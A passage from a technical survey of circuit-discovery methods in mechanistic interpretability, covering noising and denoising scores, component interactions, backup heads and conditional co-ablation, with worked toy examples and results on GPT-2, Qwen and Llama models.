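Their first change was to drop edges with unreliable signs. They recalculated the scores on ten random resamples of the data and found that 9.1% of edges changed sign for IOI in GPT-2 small, and 6.5% for multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5. They kept an edge only if a confidence interval around its average score did not include a cutoff. The filter is lenient because they divided the spread between resamples by the square root of ten. That spread already measures the uncertainty in the average, so their interval is about a third as wide as a standard one.

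The second change was to reserve a share of the circuit for the highest positive scores and fill the rest by absolute score. This helped most on IOI in GPT-2 small, where it cut the average gap between the circuit's faithfulness and 1 from 0.041 to 0.022 on validation data. The best share varied by model and task, so it had to be tuned each time.

The third change replaced the greedy search with an integer program. This gave much higher total scores, but the circuits were not much more faithful. If the total score were a good stand-in for the behaviour, raising it should have helped more. Nikankin and colleagues blame inaccurate scores and expect better ones to make the program more useful. It may also be that no score measured one edge at a time can predict how the edges behave as a set.

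The gains were modest overall. On each of two measures, the best combinations beat the greedy baseline on the test data in four of six model–task pairs and did worse in the other two.

Requiring connected circuits made more difference in Elimadi's experiments, which replaced top-k with a greedy builder and compared the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. For EAP-IG on IOI, the area with top-k was 0.87 for the ordinary model and 0.60 for the adversarially trained one. The greedy builder raised it by 0.81, roughly doubling it. These areas are far below the maximum of about 10.4, partly because the curve's logarithmic scale gives very small circuits a lot of weight.

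Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, examined how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much larger model, refuses harmful requests. Their corrupted run erased the model's refusal direction, a pattern in its activations that influences whether it refuses. They then took the top-ranked edges without requiring a path from the input:

| Top-ranked edges kept | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
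| 2,699 | 54.9% |
| 8,199 | 73.6% |
| 8,699 | 74.4% |
| 10,699 | 71.1% |

Adding the last 2,000 edges raised the total score but made the circuit less faithful. A circuit built in two stages, from the input to layer 15 and from there to the output, reached 85.6% faithfulness with the same 10,699 edges. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu searched directly from input to output and required complete paths, the first graph with comparable faithfulness (86.5%) had 21,605 edges.

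Their results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, isolate the effect of connectivity better. The target was a signal inside the model, at layer 15. The 3,000 top-scoring edges restored 103% of it without forming complete paths from the input, while a connected graph of 3,403 edges restored only 82%. The connected graph needed 16,451 edges to match the top-scoring set. The top-scoring edges did so well because they carried clean values, and some fed directly into the target. As with the stored neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example, those values already contained the results of earlier computation that the selected edges left out.

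### Why the scores do not fix k

A ranking of edges does not determine how many belong in the circuit, so researchers need another criterion, usually a minimum faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges and at least 85% faithfulness. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu adopted the same 85% threshold, while *Circuit Condensation* uses 90% of the full model's accuracy in one analysis.

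The choice can change the size of the circuit enormously. Elimadi measured how many edges each version of GPT-2 small needed for IOI:

| Faithfulness required | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

As the required faithfulness rises, the ordinary model's circuit grows from under 2% of all edges to about half of them. The ordinary model has the smaller circuit at 70%, the two models tie at 85%, and at 95% the ordinary model needs eight times as many edges as the other. Elimadi counts only sets with at least 85% faithfulness as circuits, which excludes the 70% result, but that cutoff is also a convention.

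The counts also depend on which sizes a researcher tries. Elimadi tested 8,000 edges and then 16,000, so the ordinary model could have reached 95% at any size in between. Faithfulness also doesn't always rise with k. On a task that asks for a year later than a given one, the ordinary model's circuit scored 0.94 with 2,000 edges but 0.87 with 4,000. A researcher who stops at the first size that passes may choose a circuit that would fail with more edges.

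ACDC replaces k with a threshold, and Edge Pruning replaces it with a sparsity target, but the researcher still has to choose these values. Training with Edge Pruning usually settles at a sparsity a little below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues advise setting the target above 100%. Researchers can compare methods without choosing k by averaging faithfulness over many circuit sizes, but they still have to pick a size to say which components belong to the circuit.

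## Why single scores do not predict what a set of components does

Top-k selection scores components one at a time and then uses the k highest-scoring ones as a set. Good individual scores do not guarantee a good set, even in a model with four components and no measurement error.

Call the components $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Each has the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the model's output is

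$$Y = 10\max(a, b) + 2c + d.$$

The output is 13 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Components $a$ and $b$ are redundant, so either one alone supplies the full 10 points that the pair contributes.

Noising $a$ means setting it to 0 while the other three stay at 1. The output remains 13, because $b$ still supplies the 10, so $a$ scores 0. Denoising $a$ means setting it to 1 while the other three stay at 0. The output rises from 0 to 10, so $a$ scores 10.

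| Component | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 10 |
| $b$ | 0 | 10 |
| $c$ | 2 | 2 |
| $d$ | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher wants a circuit of two components. Ranking by noising gives $c$ and $d$, and ranking by denoising gives $a$ and $b$. There are only six possible pairs, so we can run each one as a circuit, with the other two components set to 0:

| Pair kept | Output, out of 13 | Selected by |
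|---|---|---|
| $a, c$ | 12 | Neither ranking |
| $b, c$ | 12 | Neither ranking |
| $a, d$ | 11 | Neither ranking |
| $b, d$ | 11 | Neither ranking |
| $a, b$ | 10 | Denoising |
| $c, d$ | 3 | Noising |

Noising selects the worst pair, and denoising selects the second worst. More prompts or better gradient estimates would not help, because every score here is exact. Two pairs tie for best, so even an exhaustive search would not single out one circuit.

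The denoising ranking fails because $b$ adds nothing once $a$ is in the circuit. Since $a$ and $b$ play identical roles in the formula, any score that treats them alike gives them the same value. The best pairs contain exactly one of the two, but a ranking based on such a score keeps both or neither unless the cutoff falls between them.

The noising ranking has a different problem. It would give a fifth component that did nothing a score of 0, the same as $a$ and $b$. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) proves a general version of this. A fully dormant backup can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone as an irrelevant component, so no score based on those measurements can distinguish the two until the researcher removes whatever the backup stands in for.

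### AND and OR structures

Denoising can also give a zero to a component that matters. Add two components, $e$ and $f$, that work only as a pair:

$$Y = 10\max(a, b) + 2c + d + 8ef.$$

The clean output is now 21. Noising either $e$ or $f$ makes their product zero, so each has a noising effect of 8. Denoising either one alone has no effect because the other is still 0. Selecting four components by noising effect gives $e$, $f$, $c$ and $d$, which produce 11. Selecting four by denoising effect gives $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, which produce 13. The best sets of four contain $c$, $e$, $f$ and either $a$ or $b$, and produce 20.

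Heimersheim and Nanda describe such cases as logic gates. Components $a$ and $b$ form an OR gate because either is enough to produce the output, while $e$ and $f$ form an AND gate because the output needs both. In a transformer, an AND gate can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one, and an OR gate when components work in parallel, as backup heads do.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, added the ADDER gate for inputs that contribute independently, like $c$ and $d$. They wired the two heads of a one-layer transformer into each gate and used noising to run three search methods from the previous section. All three found both inputs to the AND and ADDER gates. For the OR gate, ACDC and Edge Pruning found one input, and EAP found neither.

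EAP misses both inputs to an OR gate because it scores each edge with every other edge clean. ACDC and Edge Pruning each keep one input. The choice depends on the search order in ACDC and on the masks' starting values in Edge Pruning.

Chen and colleagues then looked for the same gates in GPT-2 small on IOI. They built one circuit by noising and another of about the same size by denoising, then classified each edge as AND if it appeared only in the noising circuit, OR if only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if in both. The AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles. For example, an induction head needed input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head.

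These labels depend partly on where the researcher sets the cutoff for each circuit. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER edges will appear only in the larger circuit and be mislabeled as AND edges. But the pattern fits the roles that Wang and colleagues had already assigned to the heads, which gives it some independent support.

Since noising and denoising miss different gates, Chen and colleagues recommend combining them. For EAP, this means adding the two gradient estimates for each edge. At equal circuit sizes, removing the combined circuit did more damage than removing the noising circuit, so it had captured more of what contributes. The combined circuit was also more faithful with EAP, but not noticeably so with ACDC or Edge Pruning.

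In the six-component example, adding the two scores gives 10 each for $a$ and $b$, 8 each for $e$ and $f$, 4 for $c$ and 2 for $d$. The top four produce 18, much closer to the best possible 20. But the top three are $a$, $b$ and either $e$ or $f$, which together produce 10, while the best three produce 18. The combined score identifies every important component but not which ones duplicate each other. A complete circuit should include both $a$ and $b$, but a small faithful circuit needs only one of them.

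### Noising equals denoising plus interaction

The gap between a component's two scores has an exact formula, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues take from causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that splits an effect into the routes it takes. As before, $p$ is the clean prompt, $p'$ the corrupted prompt and $h$ the component's output. The interaction combines the outputs of four runs:

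$$\text{INT} = Y(p) - Y(p', h(p)) - Y(p, h(p')) + Y(p').$$

It follows that

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{INT}.$$

For $a$ in the four-component model, the interaction is 13 − 10 − 13 + 0 = −10, and the formula gives 0 = 10 − 10. For $c$, it is 13 − 2 − 11 + 0 = 0, so the two scores agree. For $e$ in the larger model, it is 21 − 0 − 13 + 0 = 8, and the formula gives 8 = 0 + 8.

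A negative interaction means the component matters less when the rest of the model has clean values, for example because another component can substitute for it. A positive interaction means it matters more, for example because its effect depends on another component.

The equation holds for any model and follows from cancelling terms. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' argument is about how researchers interpret the noising effect, which many treat as the effect that passes through one component. In a transformer, the residual stream always carries other information past that component, and the noising effect also includes what later layers produce by combining the two.

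The denoising effect excludes the interaction by holding everything that bypasses the component at its corrupted value. Statisticians call it "pure" for this reason, but the word can mislead because the score still depends on the context in which it is measured. A run about Alice and Bob, for example, is not the context in which the model performs the task.

### When the interaction is small

The size of the interaction depends on the prompts and on how the later layers respond to them. Let $z$ be the residual stream just after the component has added its output. Switching from the corrupted to the clean prompt changes the component's contribution to $z$ by $\delta_M$, and changes everything that bypasses the component by $\delta_B$. If $z'$ is the corrupted stream and $\Psi$ turns a stream into a logit difference, define

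$$g(s, t) = \Psi(z' + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B).$$

The four runs are the corners of a square, where $s$ and $t$ are each 0 or 1. The noising effect is $g(1,1) - g(0,1)$, and the denoising effect is $g(1,0) - g(0,0)$. Both measure what happens when $s$ goes from 0 to 1, with the bypass clean in the first case and corrupted in the second. Their difference is therefore the mixed second derivative of $g$, added up over the square:

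$$\text{INT} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,ds\,dt = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\,\delta_B.$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, which describes how curved the function is. This gives an upper limit:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|,$$

where the maximum runs over the region between the four runs. For the term $8ef$, both changes equal 1 and the mixed second derivative is 8 everywhere, so the interaction is 8, as before. The formula does not cover $\max(a,b)$, which has a kink, but the four-run definition still does. The operations in GPT-2 are smooth.

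The interaction is zero if the component has the same output on both prompts, or if nothing else in the stream changes between them. It is also zero if the effects of the two changes add, as they do when the later layers are affine (linear plus a constant). Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved six IOI heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted outputs and found that the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

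The upper limit does not measure how curved a real model is. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) notes that the condition about affine layers is only qualitative, and calculates a limit on how strongly one attention head's output can respond to a change in a single token's key or value. This limit held at all twelve places tested in another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Khemais studies edits to a model's weights, not swapped activations, and has not extended the limit across several layers. The limit therefore cannot yet rule out a large interaction between distant components.

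The prompt pair makes a large difference in practice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by noising and by denoising, then compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task | What changes between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
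| IOI | Two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | The start year's last two digits become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names replace the originals | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names replace the originals | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | The start year's last two digits become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Greater-Than prompts have the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model should continue with a number above 32.

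The lowest rank correlations may exaggerate the practical problem, because a rank correlation counts every head equally and small errors can reorder the many heads with scores near zero. Top-k selection depends mainly on the order near the top, but on IOI, at least, the two rankings also disagree there.

The same theory raises a problem for benchmarks. To test a circuit-finding method, researchers need models whose circuits they already know. They can build such models with Tracr, which compiles a short program into a transformer's weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 129 Tracr programs in InterpBench, a benchmark collection. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

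Tracr models store each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching one component therefore rarely changes how the model uses another. A method that ranks single components can do well on these models without having to handle the interactions found in GPT-2, so its score there is weak evidence of how it would perform on a model trained on text.

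### From one component to a set

When a researcher noises several components together, they also interact with one another. Let $E(S)$ be the drop in output when every component in set $S$ takes its corrupted value in a clean run. The cross-interaction of two components is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects leave unexplained:

$$X(i, j) = E(\{i, j\}) - E(\{i\}) - E(\{j\}).$$

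For three components, the cross-interaction is whatever remains after subtracting the three single effects and the three pair terms, and larger groups follow the same pattern. The effect of any set is then

$$E(S) = \sum_{i \in S} E(\{i\}) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq S \\ |T| \ge 2}} X(T).$$

In the six-component model, noising $a$ or $b$ alone does not change the metric, but noising both lowers it by 10, so their interaction adds 10 to the sum of their individual effects. Noising $e$ or $f$ alone lowers the metric by 8, and noising both also lowers it by 8, so their interaction subtracts 8 from the sum.

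The signs are easy to confuse, because a component's own interaction and its cross-interaction with a partner point in opposite directions here:

| Components | Structure | Each component's own interaction | Cross-interaction of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | OR | −10 | +10 |
| $e$ and $f$ | AND | +8 | −8 |
| $c$ and $d$ | ADDER | 0 | 0 |

A component's own interaction is its effect in a clean setting minus its effect in a corrupted one. For $a$, this is negative because $b$ is present only in the clean setting, so $a$ matters less there. The cross-interaction measures how much the noising effect of $a$ grows once $b$ is gone, so it is positive.

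Adding up noising scores keeps the first sum and drops the second, which has far more terms. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million cross-interactions, including 325 between pairs. A faithfulness test of the IOI circuit noises the 118 heads outside it, which have about $3 \times 10^{35}$ cross-interactions. Most of these terms may be negligible, but single scores cannot show that they are.

Gong and colleagues derive the same expansion and show that researchers can measure some sums of its terms without listing each term. Removing a set changes a component's effect by the total of all the component's interactions with that set, of every order. Measuring this total takes only a few runs, but the researcher must choose the set first.

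Components interact strongly in some known circuits. Gong and colleagues zeroed the three name mover heads and eight backup name mover heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit together, and the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from zeroing each head separately.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar pair among the early MLP blocks that GPT-2 small uses for Greater-Than. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate effects. An earlier study had described these blocks mainly as a chain in which each relies on the ones before it. In a pure chain, the joint effect would be smaller than the sum, because ablating an early block removes some of what the later ones use. The larger joint effect suggests that MLP 2 partly compensates for the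 loss of MLP 1. Nobody had ablated the blocks together before, so the overlap had gone unnoticed.

### What each ranking misses in the IOI circuit

The most detailed evidence comes from Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements of the IOI heads, made with three-name corrupted prompts. Name mover 9.9 has the highest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but an almost equally large negative interaction:

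$$2.575 - 2.281 = 0.294.$$

It ranks only twelfth by noising. Name mover 9.6 falls much further, from second by denoising, with an effect of 1.085, to 142nd out of 144 by noising. Its noising effect is −0.473, so removing it from the clean run slightly improves the model's answer. Ranking by absolute value would bring it back to ninth, but it would then look like a head that works against the right answer.

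The hand-found circuit has 26 heads, so the next table uses the published ranks to count how many heads from each group would be in the top 26 by signed score.

| Group | Heads in the circuit | In the top 26 by noising | In the top 26 by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Induction | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Name mover | 3 | 2 | 3 |
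| Negative name mover | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| All groups | 26 | 19 | 14 |

Noising tends to miss heads that copy the name to the output, because other heads can copy it instead. Denoising tends to miss heads that detect the repeated name, because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name and later heads there can make little use of the restored signal. For example, induction head 5.5 has a noising effect of 1.082 but a denoising effect of 0.020.

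The two lists together contain 23 of the 26 heads. The missing three are the two negative name movers and one backup, which all have negative scores in both directions. Ranking by absolute value would place these heads higher. The 26-head target is also inexact, because Wang and colleagues chose its eight backups with a cutoff they called arbitrary.

Testing heads in pairs reveals interactions that single-head scores don't measure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each S-inhibition head with each of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads. All 36 interactions were negative, as in an AND gate. The strongest, −0.503, was between S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. Without head 8.6, the effect of noising head 5.5 falls from 1.08 to 0.58, because less of head 5.5's signal reaches the name movers.

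All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions. Without head 8.6, the harm from negative name mover 10.7 falls from 1.25 to 0.62. The pair measurements show that negative name movers and induction heads relate differently to the S-inhibition heads. This difference is not visible from the two groups' own interactions, which are positive for both.

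These opposing terms can cancel in a total. The 26 noising effects add up to 5.66, while ablating all 26 heads at once lowers the logit difference by 4.75. The sum is only about a fifth too high, partly because large interactions between heads offset each other. The 36 negative pair terms add up to −3.49 and the eight positive ones to +2.62. These interactions may not cancel for a different subset of heads.

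Interactions also explain why ablating more heads can do less damage. Ablating those 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads, including the same 26, lowers it by only 3.68. Ablating all 144 did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so the result is not an artefact of averaging.

Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact. Adding this to the drop from ablating the circuit alone predicts a total drop of 6.19. The interaction between the two groups is −2.52, so the actual total is 3.68, allowing for rounding. When the circuit is already ablated, ablating the other 118 heads raises the logit difference by 1.08. Those heads therefore raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact but lower it, pushing the output towards "John", when the circuit is ablated, so no fixed score could describe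 their contribution in both cases.

### Can researchers remove the interaction?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues considered ranking by denoising, which removes the interaction from each score. As the table shows, this ranking recovers more name movers and backups but loses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. It also leaves the cross-interactions between selected components in place, as the choice of $a$ and $b$ in the four-component model illustrates.

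Using more similar prompts, such as IOI prompts with swapped names, shrinks the interaction. But both prompts then contain a repeated name, which hides the induction heads, so the experiment addresses a narrower question.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction and treating it as information about the component. A large value indicates that the component's score depends heavily on the state of the rest of the model. Measuring it requires only the noising and denoising runs that a careful study would include anyway.

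However, it does not identify the other components involved. Ablating the name movers changes the noising effect by less than 0.02 for three of the four backups that most resemble them, even though all four have negative interactions, which might suggest that they stand in for the name movers. Backup 10.2 has an interaction of only −0.07, but its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to account for all interactions, and that such a search is infeasible for current models.

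### Scores that come from sets

Additive scores can predict better when researchers fit them to the effects of sets instead of measuring each component alone. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier they divided into 22,720 filters. They first zeroed filters one at a time and used the sum of those effects to predict the result of zeroing a random 5% of the filters together. The average correlation between prediction and result was 0.34. They then zeroed 100,000 random sets for each image and fitted one score per filter to the results. On new random sets, these scores reached a correlation of 0.65.

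The fitted scores do better because each one averages a filter's effect over many settings in which other filters are missing. If we zeroed each component of the four-component model by an independent coin flip, $a$ and $b$ would each get a fitted score of 5, because each contributes 10 when the other is absent and nothing when the other is present. Neither would look irrelevant any more, but $c$ and $d$ would still score 2 and 1, so the top two would again be $a$ and $b$.

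In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) include interactions in the fitted model. They zeroed random combinations of attention heads in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history. They used the fit to decide which heads to keep. Llama was more accurate with these heads than with heads chosen by an additive fit or with the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the fit in deeper layers.

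That experiment covered one school subject and only three layers at a time, so it did not test interactions between distant layers. Butler and colleagues' method also works less well when strong interactions among many components occur without interactions among smaller groups of them.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) scores sets of components directly. Scoring every possible set is impossible, so it draws sets at random, measures each set's effect, and makes the members of high-scoring sets more likely to appear in later draws. Researchers can use the noising effect to look for sets that are necessary for the behaviour, or the denoising effect to look for sets that can restore it. The final step still ranks single components and keeps the top ones, but the ranking now reflects how they performed alongside other components.

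## Backups and other components that the ranking misses

A component can score near zero and still matter, because ablating it causes another component to take over its function. A circuit that leaves such components out may still reproduce the model's output almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues' completeness test can reveal the omission, because it ablates the same components in both the circuit and the full model and then compares the two.

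Let $C$ be the circuit, $N$ the full model and $m$ the average logit difference. Pick any set $K$ of components inside the circuit and ablate it in both. The incompleteness for that choice is

$$\big|\,m(C \setminus K) - m(N \setminus K)\,\big|,$$

and a complete circuit keeps this number small for every possible $K$. If $K$ is empty, the formula reduces to the ordinary faithfulness gap.

In the four-component example, where $Y = 10\max(a,b) + 2c + d$, the pair $a$ and $c$ looked excellent, with an output of 12 out of 13. The test gives a different picture:

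| Ablated in both | Circuit of $a$ and $c$ | Full model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| $c$ | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| $a$ | 2 | 13 | 11 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 0 | 11 | 11 |

Without $a$, the circuit produces 2 while the model still produces 13, because only the model has $b$. The pair $a$ and $b$ is less faithful, producing 10 out of 13, but its gap from the model is 3 whatever we ablate, which makes it the most complete of the six pairs. A researcher choosing two components therefore has to decide whether faithfulness or completeness matters more.

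The full test is impractical for real circuits. A 26-head circuit has about 67 million possible choices of $K$, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that testing too few of them gives unreliable results. They use a test that needs less computation, which removes the whole circuit from the model and measures how much of the behaviour is left. This is close to the single case $K = C$, and an incomplete circuit can pass it. In the six-component model, which adds the term $8ef$, the circuit of every component except $f$ passes because removing it leaves an output of 0. Run on its own, that circuit produces only 13 out of 21, because $e$ does nothing without $f$. Wang and colleagues' version of the test would catch this with an empty $K$.

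### Overdetermination, preemption and self-repair

The underlying problem is an old one in philosophy, and *Slaying the Hydra* retells the standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but if she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it anyway. Removing the actual cause therefore leaves the outcome the same. This is *preemption*, in which one cause acts before another can. If both rocks hit at the same moment, each hard enough to break the bottle, the case is *overdetermination*. Components $a$ and $b$ are a case of overdetermination, since both have their full value in the clean run.

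*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Aaron Mueller, 2024) applies these puzzles to neural networks. A method that measures what changes when one component is removed will overlook causes that have a substitute. *The Hydra Effect* (Thomas McGrath and colleagues, 2023) reports that ablating a layer of a language model can cause later layers to compensate, which researchers also call *self-repair*. Unlike overdetermination, self-repair happens during the experiment, when later components receive an altered residual stream and compute different outputs.

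Gong and colleagues measured this change in GPT-2 small. They zeroed the three name movers on IOI prompts and tracked what each group of heads wrote directly to the logit difference, leaving aside any effect through later components:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Whole model's logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

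The last row also includes MLP blocks and other contributions, so the columns don't add up to it. The backups gained 1.11, the repair their name suggests. But the other 133 heads gained slightly more, 1.17, mostly because they no longer counted against the answer. The negative name movers are the most likely source of this gain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that negative name mover 10.7 has a noising effect of −1.25 in the intact model and +0.27 once the name movers are gone. A list of backups can therefore miss a good part of the repair.

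Some self-repair happens without a dedicated backup. LayerNorm rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each component reads it, so ablating one contribution changes the scale of everything that remains. When Gong and colleagues held the scale at its intact value, the backups kept 81% of their growth in importance, so rescaling accounts for roughly a fifth of that growth.

### Combining noising and denoising

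The simplest remedy, which Chen and colleagues recommend, is to score each edge by both noising and denoising. For EAP, this only means adding two gradient estimates. The ACDC version tests each edge in a clean run and in a corrupted run, adds the two increases in KL divergence, and removes the edge only if the sum stays below the threshold. For Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues train one set of masks by noising and another by denoising, then average them, because the gradients interfered when they trained on both goals at once.

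When $a$ and $b$ feed an OR gate, ordinary ACDC discards whichever it tests first. The combined version of ACDC also restores that component in a corrupted run, where the other cannot substitute for it. Restoring it changes the output a great deal, so the combined version keeps both components.

Chen and colleagues use the gates to work out which edges each goal requires. The smallest circuit with the best faithfulness needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit that does the most damage when removed needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. Their derivation assumes that the gate feeds the output directly. If the result holds more widely, keeping faithful circuits small will tend to make them incomplete, even with perfect scores.

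It also makes the result arbitrary, since keeping any one edge of an OR gate is enough. Chen and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits from Edge Pruning, the noising versions differed on about 90 more edges than the combined versions. The gap was 22 edges for ACDC and 5 for EAP, which has little randomness.

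However, their evidence for completeness rests on the removal test, which has a blind spot for AND gates. They also acknowledge in the preprint that the lack of a significant gain in faithfulness makes it hard to demonstrate an advantage. The three gates leave out other possibilities, such as an XOR gate, which responds when exactly one of its inputs is active.

Preemption is a harder problem. Suppose a backup outputs 0 while the primary component works and switches to 1 only when the primary is removed. On the corrupted prompt it also outputs 0, because there is no name to copy. Noising and denoising the backup both replace 0 with 0, so both scores are zero and adding them doesn't help. Denoising ranks most of the IOI backups highly because they are partly active even while the primary works, but it would miss a backup that was completely inactive until the primary was removed.

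### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues deal with silent backups by ablating the primary components first. Their method, *conditional co-ablation*, starts from a set $S$ of components that a researcher already believes to be important:

1. Run the intact model and store its logits.
2. Zero each remaining component on its own and measure the effect.
3. Zero all of $S$ together and store the new logits.
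4. Zero each remaining component again, this time along with $S$, and measure the additional effect.
5. Rank the components by how much their effect grew between steps 2 and 4.

To measure an effect, they take the change $v_i$ in the logit of each vocabulary word $i$ and compute its variance, weighted by the intact model's probabilities $p_i$:

$$V(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i.$$

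Subtracting the average discards any shift that all logits share, because such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged. If $z$ stands for the logits and a subscript for what is zeroed, component $u$ gets the score

$$V(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - V(z - z_{\{u\}}),$$

averaged over prompts. The method needs about two runs per component on each prompt and no gradients. With 48 prompts it took 6 seconds for GPT-2 small's heads and 6 minutes for those of Llama-3.1-8B.

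The case for ablating in combination is clearest in the losses in logit difference that Gong and colleagues measured, from an intact value of 2.57:

| Heads zeroed | Sum of separate losses | Loss when zeroed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group has little effect while the other is present. With all eleven heads removed, about half of the original logit difference remains, so they are not the only route to the answer.

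Gong and colleagues then supplied the three name movers as $S$ and checked whether the ranking recovered the eight documented backups among the other 141 heads. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. A random ranking has an expected AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking | AUC | Backups in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in the intact model | 0.603 | 0 |
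| Effect once the name movers are gone | 0.758 | 3.0 |
| Growth between the two | 0.941 | 6.2 |
| Ratio of the two | 0.984 | 8.0 |

The counts are averages over four sets of prompts. The AUC of 0.941 somewhat overstates how well the growth score finds backups, because most of the 133 non-backups are easy to rank low. Only four of the eight backups are in the score's top eight. Still, the intact model's scores put none of the eight in the top 20, and comparing the damaged model with the intact one works much better than measuring the damaged model alone.

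The result depends on starting with the right set. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused. With those trios as $S$, the AUC fell to about 0.40. One correct name mover was enough to reach 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full trio cut it to 0.74. The method does not find $S$, and someone studying a new behaviour would not know which of these cases applied.

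Gong and colleagues also applied a limited form of the completeness test, with $K$ fixed as the three name movers. They compared the drop in logit difference in the circuit with the drop in the full model. The two drops differed by 0.47 for a circuit without the backups and by 0.24 after adding the eight heads with the most growth. Adding eight random heads instead gave a gap of 0.50, and the documented circuit had a gap of 0.30. The lowest gap, 0.18, came from adding the eight heads with the largest effects in the damaged model, only one of which was a documented backup. Circuits with largely different heads can evidently match the model under one ablation, which is why the original test requires a match for every $K$.

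In a stricter test, Gong and colleagues compared zeroing the name movers and the eight selected heads with zeroing the name movers and the documented backups. On a typical prompt, the logit differences were 0.99 apart, against 1.24 for random heads. The selected heads were reliably better than random heads, but still not a close match. They did better on the full output distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.17 against 0.47 for random heads.

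Backups have been documented only in GPT-2 small, so the tests on other models are indirect. Gong and colleagues tested eight models with up to 8 billion parameters on continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. They zeroed the four strongest induction heads along with ten more heads selected by their method, conditional co-ablation. This did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage as zeroing the same four heads with ten random ones, with an average of 6.7 times. Heads selected by a gradient score from Kramár and colleagues, which is computed entirely in the intact model, averaged 6.9 times, although conditional co-ablation did better on five of the eight models. These results show that conditional co-ablation finds heads that matter, but not that finding them requires damaging the model first.

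### Scoring sets and pinning later components

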